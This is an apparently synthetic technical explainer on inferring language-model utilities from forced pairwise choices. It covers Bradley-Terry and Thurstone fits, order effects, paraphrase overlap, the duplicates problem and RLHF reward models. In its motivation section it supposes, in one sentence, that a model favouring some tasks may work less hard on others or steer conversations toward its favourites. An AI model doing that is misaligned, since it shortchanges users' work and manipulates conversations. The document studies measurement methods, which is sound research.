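# Inferring a language model's utilities from its choices when options overlap or paraphrase each other

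## What is measured, and how options can overlap

Utility elicitation is a way to study what a language model tends to favour. Researchers write short descriptions of states of the world and repeatedly ask the model which of two it prefers. They then fit a number, called a utility, to each description, so that the model usually picks the description with the higher number. Psychologists and economists developed the technique to study people. The statistical method treats each description as a separate option, but researchers' lists often contain descriptions that repeat, include or extend one another.

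In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) ask a model typical short questions. They show it two sentences, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", ask "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", and accept only the letter A or B. Several later studies borrow this protocol. One answer gives little information, but thousands of answers, over hundreds of sentences, indicate what the model ranks high and by how much.

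*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) lists three reasons for wanting that picture. A model that favours some tasks may work less hard on others, or steer conversations towards its favourites. When a model acts on someone's behalf, its preferences may clash with that person's. And preferences may support claims about the welfare of AI systems, which already affect what companies do. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) points to commitments that the AI developer Anthropic published in November 2025. Anthropic said it would keep the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of the models it retires, question each model about its retirement beforehand, and publish the answers. Such a policy relies on being able to measure what a model prefers.

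### Preferences, orderings and scales

In most of this literature, a preference is a disposition to choose. A model prefers a horse to a kayak if it picks the horse when offered both. Wang and colleagues adopt this behavioural definition to leave aside whether a model is conscious or feels pleasure. They also distinguish stated preferences, where the model only names its choice, from revealed preferences, where it acts on that choice, and they made each of their twenty models carry out the tasks it had picked. Most work on utilities uses stated preferences.

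Economists require preferences to meet two conditions before they speak of utility. Completeness requires that for any two outcomes, the chooser either prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity requires that a chooser who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If both conditions hold over a finite list of outcomes, we can rank the outcomes, with ties where the chooser is indifferent, and represent the ranking with numbers, giving preferred outcomes higher numbers.

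Numbers of this kind only show the order of a model's preferences. Suppose a model prefers an apartment in New York to a horse and a horse to a kayak. The utilities 3, 2 and 1 fit these preferences, and so do 1000, 2 and 1, so the order doesn't show how strongly the model prefers the apartment to the horse. Measuring that requires a scale on which the size of a gap between utilities has a meaning. In this field, the gap reflects how often the model chooses one option over the other.

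Language models do not always give the same answer twice, so researchers record the share of times that a model picks x over y and treat it as an estimate of a probability. A model computes a score for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and then draws one at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) considers the case where the answer is a single letter. If the score for A exceeds the score for B by 1, the model picks A over B 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% of the time at temperature 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, it picks A every time, and its choices show only which option scores higher, not by how much. Answers can also change when the two sentences swap places or the question changes slightly.

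### The steps of a study

Researchers start with a list of outcomes, the states of affairs whose value to the model they want to know. A wording is a text that describes an outcome, and one outcome can have many wordings. An option is a wording that a prompt presents to the model as a choice. The options in one question form a menu, which in most of these studies is a pair.

A list of 500 options contains 124,750 possible pairs, so researchers usually ask the language model about only some of them. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses a list of that length and 12,500 comparisons, selecting new pairs as the answers come in. A statistical model then uses the recorded choices to estimate a utility for each option. These fitted utilities are the set of numbers that best reproduces the language model's choices.

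The usual way to check fitted utilities is to hold back some of the choices, fit the utilities to the rest, and count how many of the held-back choices the utilities predict. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) requires 85% accuracy on held-back pairs before any further analysis, and all 28 of its fits pass.

Interpreting the fitted utilities is the last and least settled step. Hung put the same 15 outcomes to eight models in five ways, such as forcing a choice between two outcomes or asking directly for an exchange rate. Five of the models gave enough usable answers to compare. Of the variance that distinguished these models from one another, 12.4% would persist if the way of asking changed, and the other 87.6% was specific to particular combinations of model, way of asking and outcome. A fitted utility therefore summarizes choices made under one procedure, and inferring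 what the language model values in general requires further argument.

### The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone formulas

Nearly all the fitting uses a random utility model. In this model, each option's value is a fixed part plus noise that varies between choices, and the chooser takes the option with the highest total. The fixed part is the utility the researcher wants to estimate. Different assumptions about the noise give different formulas for the probability of a choice.

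The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, is the simpler of the two in common use. With utilities $u_i$ and $u_j$, the probability of choosing option i over option j is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{u_i}}{e^{u_i}+e^{u_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_i-u_j)}}.$$

When two options' utilities differ by 1, the probability of choosing the higher-utility option is $1/(1 + e^{-1})$. Since $e^{-1}$ is 0.368, this is 1/1.368, or 73%. The odds are then 0.731 to 0.269, or 2.72 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.72 is 1, the same as the utility gap. For every pair, the log-odds of a choice (the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities) equal the difference between the two utilities, measured in nats. A gap of 0 nats is an even split, and each further nat multiplies the odds by 2.72.

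Some papers convert nats to Elo points, the unit of chess ratings, at about 174 points per nat. Wang and colleagues report that the types of question a model likes most and least are typically over 600 Elo points apart. A 600-point gap is about 3.5 nats, or a 97% chance that the model picks the favourite.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone had proposed a different version in 1927. In a Thurstone model each option's value comes from a normal distribution with a mean $\mu$, which serves as the utility, and a variance $\sigma^2$. If the draws for the two options are independent, their difference is normal too and the variances add, so that

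$$P(i \succ j) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. With a gap of 1 and both variances equal to 1, the fraction is 1/1.414, or 0.707, and the probability is 76%. Raise one of the variances to 3 and the same gap gives 69%. The variances let the model accommodate an option that wins and loses erratically, and Mazeika and colleagues fit one for every outcome.

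The two formulas give similar probabilities near an even split but differ more at larger utility gaps. A gap of 3 gives 95% in Bradley-Terry and 98% in Thurstone with unit variances, so gaps from the two models are not directly comparable.

Both formulas assume a single underlying ordering blurred by noise, but there is evidence against this. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) on every pair in four sets of 50 items. One set came from the Moral Machine, a collection of dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B, a model from OpenAI, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. In nearly all combinations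 of model and task, such cycles and near-cycles were too large to come from one set of scores with the same kind of independent noise on every option. Chawla and colleagues suggest that this happens because a model's answers mix several orderings, each consistent in itself. If they are right, a single fitted utility per option is an average over those orderings, which may still be useful but hides some of the disagreement between them.

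### Zero point and scale

The two formulas depend only on differences between utilities. Adding 10 to every utility leaves each predicted probability unchanged, so researchers can't infer the zero point from choices, however many they collect, and have to set it themselves.

Suppose the model picks the apartment over the horse 95% of the time and the horse over the kayak 55% of the time. Under a Bradley-Terry model, the utility gaps are 2.9 and 0.2 nats. If we set the kayak's utility to 0, the horse is at 0.2 and the apartment at 3.1. If we instead require the utilities to sum to zero, as Chawla and colleagues do in their fit, the kayak is at −1.1, the horse at −0.9 and the apartment at 2.0. Both scales give the same predictions, including a 96% chance that the model picks the apartment over the kayak.

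A utility of zero under this convention marks the average of the outcomes on the list, so the kayak's −1.1 doesn't mean that the model dislikes kayaks. If we add a fourth outcome, an asteroid striking the Earth, at 7.3 nats below the kayak and make the utilities sum to zero again, the kayak moves from −1.1 to 1.0, even though the model's preferences haven't changed.

The unit needs fixing as well. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation in a Thurstone model leaves the fraction inside $\Phi$ unchanged, so the probabilities stay the same. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* fixes the unit by giving every option a standard deviation of 1, and the Bradley-Terry formula does so by assuming noise of a standard size. Both methods measure utilities relative to the noise. A language model whose utilities spread over 6 nats answers more consistently than one whose utilities spread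 over 2 nats, but that may have little to do with caring more. For example, in the single-letter case, halving the temperature doubles every gap between utilities.

### Four kinds of overlap

The model may give only one letter in answer to a pair question, but the outcomes the options describe need not be mutually exclusive. They can overlap in at least four ways, and a coherent chooser's utilities should look different in each case.

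The simplest kind of overlap is paraphrase. "You receive a kayak" and "Someone gives you a kayak" describe almost exactly the same outcome. If a fitted utility measured only the outcome, both options would get the same number. Options with the same or almost the same meaning are near-duplicates.

With containment, one outcome is a special case of another. For example, a named candidate cannot win an election without their party winning it. Mazeika and colleagues deliberately used such options, comparing a Democratic victory in the 2028 US presidential election with victories by individual candidates, to test whether the utility of the general outcome equals the probability-weighted average of the specific outcomes' utilities. They found that it came closer to this average in larger models. Containment differs from paraphrase because the overlapping options can have very different utilities.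 Suppose that, if the party wins, the winner is one candidate with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3, and that their utilities are 2 and −1. The party's victory should then have a utility of 1.1, which is 2.1 above the second candidate's.

Options may also share a component. A trip to Rome and the same trip plus one euro differ only by the euro, which makes the second option slightly but clearly better. Studies that assemble outcomes from parts create such options. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) uses offers, each an item with a price, and assumes that an offer's utility in dollars is the item's utility minus the price. Two offers of the same item at 20 and 21 dollars should then differ in utility by exactly one dollar, whatever the item is.

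The last kind is a series of quantities, such as 10 units of something and then 100 units. This could also count as a shared component, since 100 units include 10, but the researcher usually wants the whole curve of value against amount. Mazeika and colleagues use options of the form "N units of X", and their general list includes both $10 and $500,000. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses 146 ladders of seven graded outcomes each. A coherent chooser's utilities should rise along a ladder of good things and fall along a ladder of bad ones. How much they should change from step to step is an open question, and often the one the researcher wants to answer.

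The formulas do not represent any of these relations. They treat each option as a separate name with its own value, and they assume that the noise in that value is independent of the noise in every other option's value. Two paraphrases are unlikely to meet that condition, since whatever inclines a model towards one of them on a given occasion probably inclines it towards the other. The trip with the extra euro causes a different problem. If a model takes the euro 99 times out of 100, the Bradley-Terry formula gives that pair a gap of 4.6 nats, which is more than the 3.1 nats between the New York apartment and the kayak. For menus of three or more options, the formulas also assume independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on the menu. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) lists adding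 a near-duplicate among the standard ways to make people violate this assumption. An option's fitted utility may therefore depend on which other wordings the researchers included, as well as on the outcome the option describes.

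## Asking a language model to choose

Mazeika and colleagues ask the model to choose between A and B, a format known as a forced choice. They begin the question by telling the model that the two options "describe observations about the state of the world". They ask it ten times at temperature 1, then swap the two options and ask ten more times. Suppose a model picks the horse over the kayak in 9 of 10 answers when the horse is option A, and in 7 of 10 when it is option B. They would record this as 16 out of 20, or 80%, for the horse.

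The main list has 500 outcomes, and the main experiments cover 18 open-weight and 5 proprietary models. In the version published at the NeurIPS conference later in 2025, Mazeika and colleagues report collecting 179,300 answers from each model on 8,965 pairs, which is 7% of all possible pairs. They select the pairs in rounds as the answers come in.

Twenty answers give only a coarse estimate of the probability that a model chooses an option. The estimate moves in steps of five percentage points, and its standard error is 11 points when the true probability is 50%. Mazeika and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that more samples barely changed the utilities, which is plausible, since each option appears in about 36 pairs and the errors partly cancel. The size of a strong preference is harder to estimate. A model that would take a trip with an extra euro 99 times out of 100 will take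 it in all twenty answers 82% of the time, and that result fits a utility gap of 5 nats about as well as a gap of 10.

The word "observations" in the prompt also causes a problem. It presents each option as news, and the value of news depends on what the model already believes. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge in the NeurIPS version that a model might assign a low utility to the observation that cancer has been cured if it believes this has already happened. Their prompt doesn't give models a common set of starting assumptions, so two models' utilities can differ because their beliefs differ.

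The NeurIPS version keeps the procedure but adds a comparison with a chooser that answers A or B at random. Utilities fitted to the random chooser predict 50.3% of held-out choices, compared with 92.0% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. On average, the more popular option in each pair gets 90.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 58.7% of the random chooser's. The random chooser's figure is above 50% because twenty random answers rarely split ten to ten. The comparison rules out pure noise as an explanation of GPT-4o's answers, but it doesn't rule out a habit of favouring one letter.

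### Pairs, menus, ratings and prices

Pairwise comparisons are simple and yield a probability for each pair, which the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone formulas require. But they take many questions, and they don't let the model answer that there is no difference between the two options.

Longer menus give more comparisons per question, since choosing one of ten options ranks it above the other nine, but they also have more positions to balance. *CCD-Bench* (2025) gave 17 models 2,182 dilemmas, each with ten answers from ten cultural regions, and rotated the answers so that each region appeared equally often in each position. The overall position bias was small, but when models chose the Confucian Asia answer, it was listed first 15.6% of the time, compared with the 10% expected without bias. The favoured position also differs between models. On four-option questions, *SCOPE* (2025) found that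 the ChatGPT and Llama models tended to pick the first option, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro tended to pick the last.

With very long menus, the instructions start to influence the result. In *Style over Story*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave six models a shuffled list of 200 story constraints, such as rules about tone or characters, and asked them to select some. Telling the models to pick exactly 20, instead of as many as they liked, lowered the share of picks about narrative perspective by 2.9 percentage points. When the researchers labelled the constraints by type and required five of each type, the share about tone and mood fell by 3.8 points. These shifts are modest, but a researcher could easily mistake them for preferences.

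A model can rate each option separately, which allows ties, or compare two options directly. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested both methods on 600 pairs of cover letters. GPT-4o had rewritten each letter in two opposing cultural styles, for example individualist and collectivist. Five models either rated their preference between the two letters or rated each letter separately. Separate ratings clustered around the neutral point, while direct comparisons spread out more and reached further into the negative range. The average preference also differed between the methods by a statistically significant amount for three of the six cultural dimensions.

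Two paraphrases will often get the same score on a five-point scale, but so will many outcomes that a model would rank if it saw them side by side, so equal scores don't show that two options are near-duplicates. Ratings are also subject to order effects. When Khan and colleagues reversed the order of the answers on opinion-survey questions, so that "very important" came last, the models' average answers often moved by more than the typical difference between countries.

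Researchers can also ask the model for a price. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* points out that a numerical judgment gives a trade-off in dollars directly, whereas recovering one from binary choices requires making offers at varying prices and fitting a choice model. The direct number is useful only if the model's numbers agree with one another, which the study tested.

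Experimental economists use price lists, which present a series of choices with rising amounts, and budget tasks, in which the chooser divides a sum between uses. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) adapts fifteen such instruments and fits them with a rule that allows for lapses. In the rule's usual form, the model picks at random from the menu with some small probability, and otherwise follows the same exponential formula as Bradley-Terry, extended to more than two options. Without the lapse term, a single lapse on an easy question can shift the fitted utilities a lot. These instruments suit outcomes with amounts attached, but they can't compare outcomes without them, such as owning a kayak and a fall in global poverty.

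### Sampled answers and token probabilities

For many models, researchers can read the next-token probabilities instead of sampling answers. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* takes the probabilities of the two answers and rescales them to sum to one. A single query then gives the exact probability that ten or twenty samples only estimate, and it can distinguish a 99% preference from a 99.99% one.

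Rescaling can hide refusals. If a model gives A a probability of 60% and B 20%, the rescaled probability of A is 75%. It is also 75% if the model gives A 0.6% and B 0.2% because it is about to refuse. Sampling answers would reveal the refusals, but researchers would then have to decide how to count them. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* gives each option half a vote when an answer is unreadable. This keeps the pair in the data but makes a refusal look the same as indifference.

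Token probabilities also can't replace sampling when the model reasons before it answers. *Incoherent Values?* uses two versions of the forced-choice prompt, one that allows only a letter and one that invites the model to reason before answering. In the second version, the probability of the final letter depends on the preceding reasoning, which varies between attempts, so the researcher has to sample whole responses. The choice of version can affect the results. In the cover-letter experiment, asking for reasons produced some of the largest shifts that Khan and colleagues measured, with effect sizes from 0.015 to 0.77 depending on the cultural dimension.

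### Order effects

An order effect is a tendency to choose the option in a given position, or with a given label, regardless of its content. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examines 27 runs in which models chose between two texts, shown in both orders. GPT-3.5 chose the first text 11% of the time in one run, and Llama 3.1 70B chose it 92% of the time in another. In the median run, swapping the order changed which text the model chose for 40% of the items, and this figure ranged from 8% to 84% across runs.

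Some newer models look more balanced. In *PerSo* (2026), a test of social intelligence, 12 of 15 models picked the first option between 45% and 58% of the time, while Gemma-27B and two DeepSeek models picked the second 60% to 65.5% of the time. But an overall rate near 50% is only weak evidence that position doesn't affect a model's choices. If the order is random, a model with clear views on most pairs will pick the first option about half the time, even if it decides all the other pairs by position. Biases toward the first option on some questions and the second on others can also cancel out in the overall rate.

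Researchers disagree about whether models respond to an option's position or to its letter. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites Zheng and colleagues, who traced most of the bias to the letter, and other work that found a preference for "A" across 43 models even when the options were in random order. The dispute has little practical effect when there are only two options. The standard prompt always lists A first, so swapping the two texts balances position and letter together. Changing only the letters would leave any position bias in place.

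A small extension of the Bradley-Terry formula shows what balancing does. Let $d$ be the utility gap between options x and y, and let $b$ be an order effect, also in nats, in favour of whatever stands at A. Then

$$P(x \mid x \text{ at A}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(d+b)}}, \qquad P(x \mid x \text{ at B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(d-b)}}.$$

If $d$ is zero, the two probabilities sum to one and their average is exactly 50%, however large the bias. If $d$ isn't zero, the average stays on the right side of 50% but understates the gap. With $d = 1$ and $b = 2$, the model picks x 95% of the time when x is listed as A and 27% of the time when it is listed as B. The average is 61%, which implies a gap of 0.45 nats, less than half the true one. With $d = 4$ and the same bias, the average is 94%, which implies a gap of 2.7 nats. Averaging therefore shrinks small gaps proportionally more than large ones, and we would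 expect small gaps between near-duplicates.

Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities avoids the shrinkage. In the first example the log-odds are 3 and −1, and their mean is 1, the true gap. This works well with token probabilities but poorly with ten samples, because the log-odds are infinite if the model picks the same option all ten times. One can also estimate the order effect as a separate term alongside the utilities, as Buchanan and Foster do.

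### Does "always pick A" mean indifference?

Mazeika and colleagues interpret order effects as a model's way of expressing indifference. They argue that a model with no preference between two options still has to answer, so it picks the same letter whichever order the options come in. Averaging over both orders turns these answers into a 50/50 split, which is how a random utility model represents a tie.

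Mazeika and colleagues give the example of a choice between a car and a sum of money. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answers A whichever option is listed first. In both orders, it picks the money when the sum is $10,000 and the car when the sum is $1,000. The model therefore responds to what the options say, and the letter determines its answer only at sums in between. On pairs where neither option won 70% of the answers, GPT-4o often favoured A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured B. The researchers also fitted utilities with and without averaging over orders, for a wide range of models, and found that averaging gave much better predictions of held-out choices. They call this "strong evidence" for the indifference hypothesis.

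The held-out result does not show that the model is indifferent, because averaging removes a bias towards one letter whatever its cause, and so should improve the fit either way. For example, a model might prefer x to y by 1 nat and have an order effect of 4 nats. If we record only one order, x appears to lead by 5 nats or trail by 3, depending on the order. Over thousands of pairs, errors of this size make the utilities hard to fit. Averaging the two orders puts x at 52%, which is on the correct side, and the fit improves. But this model is not indifferent, since it would pick x 73% of the time without the order effect.

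The car example has the same weakness. Suppose the order effect is a constant 4 nats in favor of A, and the model values the car the same as $3,000, 8 nats less than $10,000, and 8 nats more than $1,000. The formula then gives at least 98% for A in both orders at $3,000, and at least 98% for the better option in both orders at the other two amounts. Mazeika and colleagues report this pattern, but a constant bias can produce it without any strategy for expressing indifference, because the bias determines the choice only when the options are close in utility.

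Suppose GPT-4o answered A in both orders at $3,500 as well as at $3,000. If it were exactly indifferent between the car and each sum, then by transitivity it would be indifferent between the two sums, but it would presumably rather have $3,500. So always picking A across a range of amounts can't mean exact indifference throughout the range. It might mean that the difference in value between the car and the money is too small to overcome the bias, or that the model has no settled ranking of cars against money.

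To separate the explanations, we can calculate $b$ for each pair as half the difference between the log-odds in the two orders. If the model has a plain bias, $b$ should be about the same for every pair, whereas if it uses the letter to express indifference, $b$ should be large for ties and close to zero elsewhere. Buchanan and Foster offered models options that varied in mean and variance, and found that position affected choices mostly when the two options were close in utility. Both explanations predict that. However, they also say that the bias itself depends on the menu and that their single estimate is an average over menus, which is some evidence against a constant bias. This doesn't tell us why the bias varies. For example, a model could rely on the letter because it is uncertain, which is the cause Pezeshkpour and Hruschka proposed for order effects on multiple-choice questions with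 right answers.

### Paraphrases as a check

All these tests are easier if we know in advance which pairs are ties, and paraphrases give us such pairs. A chooser that sees "You receive a kayak" and "Someone gives you a kayak" as the same should split 50/50 after averaging over both orders, however large its order effect. With the car and the money, a researcher can only infer that the two are equal from the model's answers, whose meaning is in dispute.

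The average alone is not enough, as these four patterns for a pair of paraphrases show.

| First wording chosen when at A | First wording chosen when at B | Average | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | No preference and no order effect |
| 100% | 0% | 50% | Position decides |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | Preference for one wording, no order effect |
| 95% | 27% | 61% | Both a preference and an order effect |

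In the last two rows, the model favours one of two texts that mean the same thing. This is a wording effect, the part of an option's fitted utility that comes from its phrasing rather than the outcome it describes. Sampling error can look like a wording effect when the counts are small. A model that answers at random will pick the same wording in 15 or more of 20 answers about 4% of the time, so a list with fifty pairs of paraphrases should contain about two such cases by chance.

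The indifference hypothesis predicts the second row, but a strong bias would produce it too. Pairs that are close but not tied, such as $3,000 and $3,010, can separate the two explanations, because no sensible chooser is indifferent between them. If a model always picks A for the paraphrases but takes the larger sum in both orders, picking A works as a sign of indifference. If it always picks A for both kinds of pair, the bias is overriding small differences, and the 50/50 average for $3,000 and $3,010 is an error. Mazeika and colleagues base their case on the car, the low-confidence pairs and the held-out fit, none of which includes this comparison.

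### Offering a neutral answer

A more direct way to test whether a model is indifferent is to offer it a "No preference" option. Khan and colleagues did this for the finding in *Utility Engineering* that GPT-4o appears to value lives in some countries above lives in others. Using the same 11 countries, they asked GPT-4o, at temperature 1, to compare saving one person from country A with saving one person from country B. One version used a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, and the other used a four-point scale without the midpoint. They ran every pair in both directions, three times, and averaged each country's scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

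On the five-point scale, GPT-4o chose "No preference" in 100% of the comparisons, so every country scored 0.50. On the four-point scale, some countries scored higher than others. Khan and colleagues conclude that the answers are largely constructed in response to the format, and that calling them deeply ingrained biases risks blaming the model for an artefact of the test.

Their experiment is not an exact replication, because they compared one life with one life and averaged ratings, whereas Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of lives and derived exchange rates from fitted curves. "No preference" may also be a learned answer. Mazeika and colleagues note that a model may deny ranking nationalities when asked outright, even though its choices imply a ranking. Both the denial and the choices are evidence about its preferences. The experiment does show that a forced choice can't distinguish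 a preference the model would state freely from a slight lean that appears only when it has to pick.

The result also counts against the indifference hypothesis. If GPT-4o expressed indifference by always favouring option A, the four-point scores should have cancelled out over the two directions and left every country at 0.50, but they didn't. Either GPT-4o wasn't indifferent and the neutral answers on the longer scale were misleading, or it was indifferent and broke ties by country as well as by position. With three repeats per question, some of the unevenness could also be noise.

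The NeurIPS version of *Utility Engineering* does not cite Khan and colleagues, but it adds a paragraph defending averaging. In it, Mazeika and colleagues argue that order effects do not contaminate the preferences, and that all that matters is whether the utilities reach high accuracy once averaging has removed those effects. High accuracy would show that the forced answers follow a consistent ranking, but not whether the model would express that ranking if it could give a neutral answer.

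Other experiments suggest that offering a neutral answer often changes little. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) added "Prefer not to answer" as a third choice in paired questions about social bias. The models used it, but the measured bias rarely moved by more than 5 percentage points, and when they chose one of the other answers, their preferences closely resembled those from the forced version. The difference from Khan and colleagues' results may be due to the subject, since all of Khan and colleagues' questions invited the same principled answer. It may also be due to the wording, because declining to answer is not the same as having no preference.

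Answer order also affects how often a model chooses a neutral answer. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) rotated the answers to questions about social bias and found that the model chose "unknown" 92.6% of the time when that answer was listed first and about 95% of the time when it was second or third. The averages are close, but on 7.8% of the questions the model switched between "unknown" and a definite answer when only the order changed.

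### A recommended protocol

For a study whose options may overlap, the evidence supports the following procedure.

1. Ask about pairs, and state in the prompt what the model should take as the current situation. Pairs need only two orders to balance position, and a shared starting point makes utilities easier to compare between models.
2. Put every pair in both orders, equally often, and store the two results separately. Randomizing the order of a pair that appears only once turns the bias into noise, and storing only the average hides the difference between a model that has no preference and one that always picks A.
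3. Read token probabilities where they are available and the model answers at once. Otherwise take at least ten samples per order at a fixed temperature, and more for pairs of special interest. Changing the temperature changes the size of the gaps.
4. Estimate the order effect as a separate term, or average the log-odds. Averaging probabilities is acceptable for ranking outcomes but compresses the small gaps between similar options.
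5. Include some pairs of paraphrases and some pairs that differ by a trifle. The paraphrases measure wording effects, and the trifles show whether the order effect is hiding real differences.
6. Repeat part of the study with a "no preference" answer, in varying positions, and count refusals separately. This shows which parts of the ranking appear only under forced choice, and it keeps a refusal from passing as a tie.

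## What the standard choice model assumes about similar options

The Bradley-Terry formula is the two-option case of a rule for menus of any length, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. Luce gave each option a positive number $v_i$, which we can call its strength. The probability of choosing option i from a menu M is its share of the total strength on the menu:

$$P(i \mid M) = \frac{v_i}{\sum_{j \in M} v_j}.$$

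If we write each option's strength as $e^{u_i}$, the choice model reduces to Bradley-Terry when the menu has two options. With utilities of 3.1 for the New York apartment, 0.2 for the horse and 0 for the kayak, the strengths are 22.2, 1.2 and 1. A language model offered all three should pick the apartment 91% of the time, the horse 5% and the kayak 4%.

IIA follows in one step. When we divide the probabilities of two options on the same menu, the sum in the denominator cancels:

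$$\frac{P(i \mid M)}{P(j \mid M)} = \frac{v_i}{v_j}.$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the menu, so the odds of choosing the horse over the kayak are 1.22 to 1 with or without the apartment. A new option must therefore reduce every existing option's probability of being chosen by the same proportion, whether or not it resembles them. That is plausible for a horse, a kayak and an apartment, but not if the new option is a second wording of the kayak.

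### Where independent noise comes in

A random utility model can produce the same formula as Luce's rule, even though Luce's rule has no noise term. Suppose option i has the value $u_i + \varepsilon_i$, where the noise $\varepsilon_i$ follows a standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The probability that a Gumbel draw falls below x is $\exp(-e^{-x})$. Economists also call the Gumbel the extreme-value distribution, and psychologists call it the double exponential.

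Option i wins with a value of x if every other option's value falls below x. If the draws are independent, we can multiply the density of option i at x by the probability that each of the others falls below x, and then integrate over x. With $S = \sum_{j \in M} e^{u_j}$, the product simplifies to

$$P(i \mid M) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{u_i}\, e^{-x} \exp\left(-S e^{-x}\right) dx = e^{u_i}\int_0^\infty e^{-St}\,dt = \frac{e^{u_i}}{S},$$

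where the second step substitutes t for $e^{-x}$. This is Luce's formula with $v_i = e^{u_i}$, and in this form economists call it the multinomial logit. The derivation needs independence at the point where we multiply the probabilities. If a high draw for one option makes a high draw for another more likely, we can't multiply them, and the formula no longer follows.

Holman and Marley derived Luce's formula this way in the 1960s, but they did not show that it was the only way. Yellott (1977) showed in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* that among models with independent, identically distributed noise, only Gumbel noise reproduces the formula when the data include menus of three as well as pairs. Other distributions also reproduce it when the data consist of pairs alone, although Yellott found them unappealing.

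A Thurstone model with independent normal noise therefore does not satisfy IIA exactly, but it still treats duplicates as unrelated options. If three options have equal means and independent, identically distributed noise, each wins a third of the time by symmetry, whatever the shape of the noise and however similar two of the options are.

### The red bus and the blue bus

Transport researchers teach the problem with a commuter who can go to work by car or by bus. In Bierlaire's *Nested logit models*, both trips take the same time and nothing else matters, so the two options have equal utility and the logit gives each a probability of 1/2. Now suppose that some of the buses are red and some are blue, and that the menu lists them separately. All three options have equal utility, so the logit gives each 1/3. Listing the colours separately cuts the car's share from 50% to 33%, although it gives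 drivers no reason to switch. A more plausible result is 1/2 for the car and 1/4 for each bus.

The economist Gérard Debreu raised this kind of objection in 1960, soon after Luce published his rule. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, point out that no choice of strengths can remove it. If the commuter is equally likely to choose either option in every pair, all three strengths must be equal, and the rule then gives each option a probability of one third. Researchers who estimate such models call this the duplicates problem.

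Researchers who infer utilities from choices run the calculation in the other direction. Suppose a commuter really does choose 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and we fit a logit to those shares. The log-odds of the car against the red bus are

$$u_{\text{car}} - u_{\text{red}} = \ln\frac{1/2}{1/4} = \ln 2 = 0.69 \text{ nats}.$$

This utility gap predicts that the commuter will pick the car over a red bus 67% of the time when those are the only options, but the true figure is 50%. The commuter doesn't prefer the car in any pairwise choice, so the car's higher estimated utility comes entirely from listing the bus twice.

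The error grows with the number of duplicates. If an outcome has n interchangeable wordings among the options, each wording gets 1/n of the outcome's share, which lowers its fitted utility by ln n. With ten wordings the error is 2.3 nats, enough to turn a predicted 50–50 choice into 91% to 9%.

Duplicate options can also reverse a preference. Gul and colleagues describe someone who picks a bus over a train 60% of the time, whatever the colour of the bus. When the menu has three buses and a train, the train keeps its 40% and each bus gets 20%. In log-odds, each bus leads the train by 0.41 nats in a pairwise choice, but the train leads each bus by 0.69 nats on the full menu, a total shift of 1.10 nats, or ln 3.

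All of this assumes that the chooser treats the two buses as one option. Gul and colleagues stress that a researcher can't establish this by looking at the buses, because someone who cares about colour may see a red bus and a red car as closer substitutes than a red bus and a blue bus. They therefore define two options as duplicates if swapping one for the other, on any menu, leaves the probabilities of all the remaining options unchanged. For language models, only an experiment can show whether two paraphrases split one share of the choice probability or each draw a full share.

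### What duplicates do to a reward model

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, give a text version of the bus example. Three messages each guess a person's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". If half the population prefers dogs, "dog" should be chosen half the time, whether or not "feline" is an option. A logit model with equal utilities gives "dog" a probability of 1/2 against "cat" alone, but 1/3 when "feline" is added. Xu and colleagues conclude that human preferences over text can't satisfy IIA, because almost any message has others that are virtually equivalent to it.

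Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to turn a raw language model into an assistant. In the usual version, people choose between candidate responses, and developers fit a reward model to those choices with the logit formula. They then train the language model to produce responses with a high reward. The reward is a fitted utility, so duplicates can distort it in the same way.

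Suppose 60% of people prefer one kind of message, 40% prefer another, and everyone is indifferent between messages of the same kind. If a menu holds two messages of the popular kind and one of the other, the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. The logit then assigns the less popular kind a utility ln(4/3), or 0.29 nats, higher than that of each popular message. If we remove one of the popular messages, the shares become 60% and 40%, and the popular kind's utility is 0.41 nats higher.

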